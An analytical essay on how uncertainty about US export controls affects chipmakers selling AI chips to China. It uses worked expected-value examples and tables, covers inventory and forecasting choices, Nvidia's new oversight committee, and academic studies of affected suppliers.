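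A margin below the limit is much less useful if BIS starts to measure something else. The A800 was almost a quarter below the 2022 limit on link speed, but this didn't help once BIS stopped measuring links. Likewise, Nvidia could have halved the H20's TPP and still received the April 2025 letter.

The margin's effect on a chip's performance depends on how customers use the chip. A further 10% cut in the H20's TPP would barely affect text generation for a moderate number of users, while a 10% cut in its memory bandwidth would slow it by about 10%. A company can therefore leave a generous margin on a feature its customers hardly use, but BIS is most likely to restrict the features customers value most next.

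### A worked example

A hypothetical company spends $0.5 billion to develop a chip for China. It expects a profit of $1 billion in each of eight quarters, but it makes a quarter's sales only if the rule has not changed by then. It also holds $3 billion of inventory that becomes worthless if the rule changes. The chance of a change is the same in every quarter.

If *p* is the chance of a change and *s* = 1 − *p* is the chance of surviving a quarter, the expected profit from sales in billions of dollars is *s* + *s*² + … + *s*⁸. The chance that the rule changes at some point in the eight quarters is 1 − *s*⁸. Therefore:

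Expected gain = (*s* + *s*² + … + *s*⁸) − 3 × (1 − *s*⁸) − 0.5

With a 10% chance of change per quarter, the company expects $5.1 billion from sales, $1.7 billion in inventory losses and $0.5 billion in development costs, for a gain of about $2.9 billion. With a 30% chance, it expects $2.2 billion from sales, $2.8 billion in inventory losses and the same development costs, for a loss of about $1.1 billion. The company breaks even when the chance of change is just under 22% per quarter.

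The result is very sensitive to whether the company can sell its stock elsewhere.

| Share of the stock's cost recovered | Gain at 10% | Gain at 20% | Gain at 30% | Break-even chance per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9 billion | $0.3 billion | −$1.1 billion | 22% |
| Half | $3.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.3 billion | 33% |
| All | $4.6 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.7 billion | 67% |

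Nvidia's history suggests a chance of about 20% per quarter. In the ten quarters between October 2022 and April 2025, the company twice lost the market for data center chips it had designed to fit the thresholds. Two events are far too few for a reliable estimate, but at 20% the imaginary project would barely be worth doing if the stock had no other buyers.

The average also doesn't show how often the company would lose money. The company needs at least four quarters of sales to cover its costs, so it loses money if the rule changes before then. The chance of a loss is 34% if the rule has a 10% chance of changing each quarter. At 20% per quarter, the chance of a loss rises to 59%, even though the expected gain is still positive. Nvidia can absorb several such losses before a product succeeds, but a startup may not survive the first one.

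The example also helps show when a design margin is worth its cost. Suppose the company could make a change less likely by giving up 12% of its quarterly profit. If the chance of a change started at 10%, the margin would be worthwhile only if it cut that chance to about 8% or less. Such a reduction is plausible for a margin on memory bandwidth if officials are worried about inference, but not for a margin on a specification they no longer care about.

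### How much stock to order and where else to sell it

A company can reduce its possible loss by ordering fewer chips at a time, but it may then run out. If the imaginary company halved its stock to $1.5 billion and lost a quarter of its sales as a result, its expected gain would fall from $2.9 billion to $2.5 billion at a 10% chance of change, but rise from $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion at a 20% chance. The smaller order is better when the chance is above about 14%.

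The example is harsher than Nvidia's experience in one respect. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge equaled about 1.3 quarters of gross profit on the H20, compared with three quarters' profit in the example. This estimate assumes a gross margin of 50% and quarterly H20 sales of about $7.1 billion, which is what Nvidia would have sold in the quarter when the letter arrived if it had been able to ship all the H20s it planned to.

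Nvidia (2025) reported selling some H20s outside China, but those sales released reserves equal to only 4% of the charge. In the example, recovering 4% of the stock's cost would raise the break-even by less than one percentage point. The US government later licensed some H20 sales to China, but Nvidia says Chinese restrictions kept it from selling the remaining stock.

AMD did better by waiting. In November 2025, according to TrendForce, Chief Executive Lisa Su said the company had received some licenses for the MI308 and was keeping part-finished stock ready in case the Chinese market opened. AMD then sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the fourth quarter and released about $360 million of reserves, 45% of its original charge. Recovering that share would raise the example's break-even from 22% to a little over 31%. Part-finished stock lets the company delay the remaining costs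 until it has a buyer and still deliver sooner than if it started from raw wafers.

Memory that Nvidia can use in several products is a much smaller risk than finished chips designed for one country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, with the latest increase coming from multiyear memory contracts. Nvidia expects to fulfill only $69 billion of that by the end of January 2027. The remaining 82% extends over a period in which BIS could easily change the rules again, but these commitments cover the whole company.

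A chipmaker also loses less revenue from a closed market when customers elsewhere are short of chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 remote access rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's Chief Financial Officer, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. They could both be right, since Jefferies estimated the business at risk and Kress considered what would replace it. Nvidia would lose this protection if demand fell, and it never had it for the H20, which few customers outside China wanted.

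Nvidia warns that further controls could disrupt its distribution because it stores many of its products in Hong Kong. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a new license requirement for China could stop a company from sending goods to its own warehouse there, even if the final customers are in other countries.

### When it pays to wait

Even when an investment has a positive expected gain, a company may do better to wait if it might soon learn something important, because it can then invest only if the news is good. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, develops the idea at length. The idea applies when a company can delay an investment but can't get its money back afterward.

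Suppose the imaginary company doesn't know whether the chance of a rule change is 10% or 30% per quarter, and considers the two equally likely. If it invests now, it expects to gain $0.9 billion, the average of the results for the two cases. Suppose also that a new head of BIS will announce a policy next quarter that shows which figure is right. If the company waits and invests only if the chance is 10%, it expects to gain about $1.2 billion, even after losing one of its eight quarters and allowing for the chance that the rule changes while it waits.

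The advantage of waiting shrinks quickly as the delay grows. If the answer takes two quarters, waiting and investing now are each worth about $0.9 billion. If it takes three, waiting is worth only $0.7 billion, and the company should invest now.

Waiting is valuable only if the company learns something by doing so. If the rules have a 10% chance of changing every quarter and no decision is scheduled, a chipmaker that waits gives up sales and learns nothing. This is often the situation with export controls, because BIS follows no schedule. A review with a known date would give companies a better reason to wait and shorten the time they need to wait.

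A company can also invest in stages. It might finish the design and order parts with long lead times that it can use elsewhere, but delay permanent changes to the dies until it has customers and has seen the latest rule. This approach costs more than waiting but loses less time. It also reduces the risk that Chinese customers will design their systems around a competitor's chip.

### Why a vague limit can cause too much or too little caution

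The company has so far known what the current rule allows, but since April 2025 it has also had to guess how much capability the government will tolerate in a chip that meets the rule. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Richard Craswell and John Calfee, 1986) shows that a vague limit can make companies less careful.

Uncertainty weakens a company's incentive to be cautious because some companies that exceed the proper limit will escape punishment. It also gives companies a reason to be more careful, since each extra bit of caution reduces the chance of punishment. Craswell and Calfee found that companies tend to be too cautious when the uncertainty is small and can be too careless when it is large.

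In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker earns $1 billion for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth in its chip, up to the 4 terabytes per second its hardware can provide. It loses $4 billion if the bandwidth exceeds a limit that officials have in mind but haven't published.

| Where the company thinks the limit is | Its best choice | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 TB/s | 3 TB/s | $3 billion |
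| Anywhere from 2.8 to 3.2 TB/s | 2.8 TB/s | $2.8 billion |
| Anywhere from 0 to 6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | $1.3 billion |

The average limit is 3 terabytes per second in every row. In the second row, raising bandwidth from 2.8 to 2.9 terabytes per second earns $0.1 billion more but adds a 25% chance of losing $4 billion, so the company stays at 2.8, even though officials would probably have allowed more. In the third row, an extra terabyte per second earns $1 billion more and adds a one-in-six chance of the same loss, or $0.67 billion on average, so the company builds the fastest chip it can.

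Nvidia's behavior is consistent with this. After Raimondo's vague warning in 2023, it sold the H20 with very fast memory, but after the 2025 letter it kept two new products just below the reported memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. However, Nvidia may simply have been obeying the letter, and its reasons for the H20's design are not public.

The theory fits export controls imperfectly because Craswell and Calfee focused mainly on companies that pay damages for past conduct. When BIS tightens a rule or sends a letter, the company usually keeps its profits from earlier sales and loses only its unsold inventory and its future market. This gives the company less reason to be cautious, especially if it can sell quickly and hold little inventory. If the government wants chipmakers to stay well away from a capability, a rough published figure may therefore work better than a stern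 warning without one.

### Leaving China out of the forecast

Nvidia and AMD responded to the 2025 letters by leaving the affected Chinese sales out of their forecasts. Nvidia excluded all data center computing revenue from China in its February, May and August 2026 forecasts, and its total revenue exceeded each forecast.

| Forecast issued | Forecast revenue for the next quarter | Actual revenue |
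|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion |
| May 2026 | $91.0 billion | $96.2 billion |
| August 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion |

The first two forecasts come from Nvidia's results for the January and April quarters. In the last row, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China accounts for almost a third of the difference. Investors got a pleasant surprise instead of a loss, which is the main advantage of leaving an unreliable market out of a forecast.

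AMD excluded the MI308 from its forecasts in the second half of 2025, and AMD (2025) reported no revenue from shipping it to China in the third quarter. Once it had licenses and customers, it included about $100 million of Chinese MI308 sales in its forecast for the first quarter of 2026. This is a reasonable middle course because it shows investors the sales the company is fairly confident about and leaves out those that still depend on governments.

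However, leaving a market out of the sales forecast doesn't prevent losses on chips bought for it. Nvidia took its $0.4 billion charge on H200 stock and purchase commitments in a period when it was forecasting no such sales. A company that regards a market as closed should also stop ordering chips for it, because continued orders are a bet on that market that doesn't appear in the forecast.

Similar charges can affect two companies' profits very differently. The MI308 charge reduced AMD's adjusted gross margin from about 54% to 43% in the second quarter of 2025. AMD (2026) reports an operating loss of $134 million for that quarter, which would have been a profit of about $670 million without the charge. Nvidia's charge took a similar share of revenue, but the company still had an adjusted operating profit of almost $22 billion.

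### What Nvidia tells investors, and its new board committee

Besides the risk that controls arrive before a product does, Nvidia warns that it may be unable to sell its inventory or develop a replacement that needs no license. It also warns that it may lose a sale while the government is still considering the license, and that customers may prefer competitors whose products seem less likely to face restrictions. These warnings are useful because several describe things that have already happened. But Nvidia doesn't say how likely these outcomes are or how much of its current inventory depends on a particular rule, so investors can't do the calculation above themselves.

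On November 17, 2026, Nvidia set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls*, its members are directors Suzanne Nora Johnson, who chairs it, Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee will oversee Nvidia's compliance programs, work with independent experts and meet at least four times a year. Nvidia's existing national security and trade compliance teams report to the committee and, for daily operations, to the chief executive. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia delays quarterly report, flags top management failures* reported that Nvidia also created the post of chief compliance officer that month, for the first time in its 33 years.

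The committee's announced task is compliance. Deciding how much to invest in a compliant product is a separate task, but the two should be considered together. Before approving a large order, directors need to know which rule the product depends on, how close the product is to that rule's limit and where else the company could sell it. Quarterly meetings are frequent enough for that review but too infrequent for responding to a letter that takes effect immediately, so the committee would have to agree in advance on who can stop shipments and cancel orders.

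Nvidia's latest quarterly filing is for the July quarter. It missed the deadline for its October-quarter filing after finding "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, and has until December 9 to file, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused errors in its published accounts. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that a board investigation into senior executives' relationships also covers possible breaches of export control rules. Nvidia is separately reviewing some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan and what they mean for its accounts, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. Neither the investigation nor the review has established a violation yet.

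One of the weaknesses was in how information moves within the company. This affects planning as well as compliance, because lawyers may know that a rule is about to change while another department is placing orders that depend on that rule.

### What studies of affected companies have found

Researchers have measured how export controls affect US suppliers, but the effect of uncertainty about future controls is much harder to measure. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva studied US companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. The average loss in market value was $857 million and the total was $130 billion, which implies about 150 affected suppliers. The suppliers also had lower profits, employed fewer people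 and borrowed less from banks.

A supplier's shares may fall because it has lost a customer, because investors expect it to lose others, or because China may retaliate, and the share price alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The study's best evidence that suppliers were cautious is that affected suppliers also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover. Those sales were still legal, so fear of future controls is a plausible explanation. But the Chinese customers may have left first, to avoid depending on American suppliers.

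*How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020), by Antonio Varas and Raj Varadarajan of Boston Consulting Group, covers the 25 largest US semiconductor companies. In each of the three quarters after the United States restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, the median company's revenue was 4% to 9% lower than a year earlier. This is weaker evidence because the whole chip industry was in a downturn in 2019 and there is no comparison group of unaffected companies. The figures also include revenue lost for any reason, so they don't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

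The CSIS survey of exporters is more relevant to this question, but it mainly covered delays in a licensing system already in force and didn't measure the value of the opportunities companies had given up.

Research on tariffs shows that economists can sometimes isolate the effect of uncertainty. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it faced a yearly risk that Congress would let US tariffs on its goods rise sharply. The tariffs changed little when that threat ended. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017) that removing the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

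There is no equally clean comparison for AI chips, because BIS has usually created uncertainty and stopped sales at the same time. The April 2025 letters might still allow a partial test. Researchers could compare chipmakers that received no letter but sold products similar to the H20 with chipmakers whose products had little in common with it. If the first group cut investment or withdrew from China while its sales were still legal, that would be better evidence of the cost of uncertainty than Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge, which mostly reflects a market that had closed.
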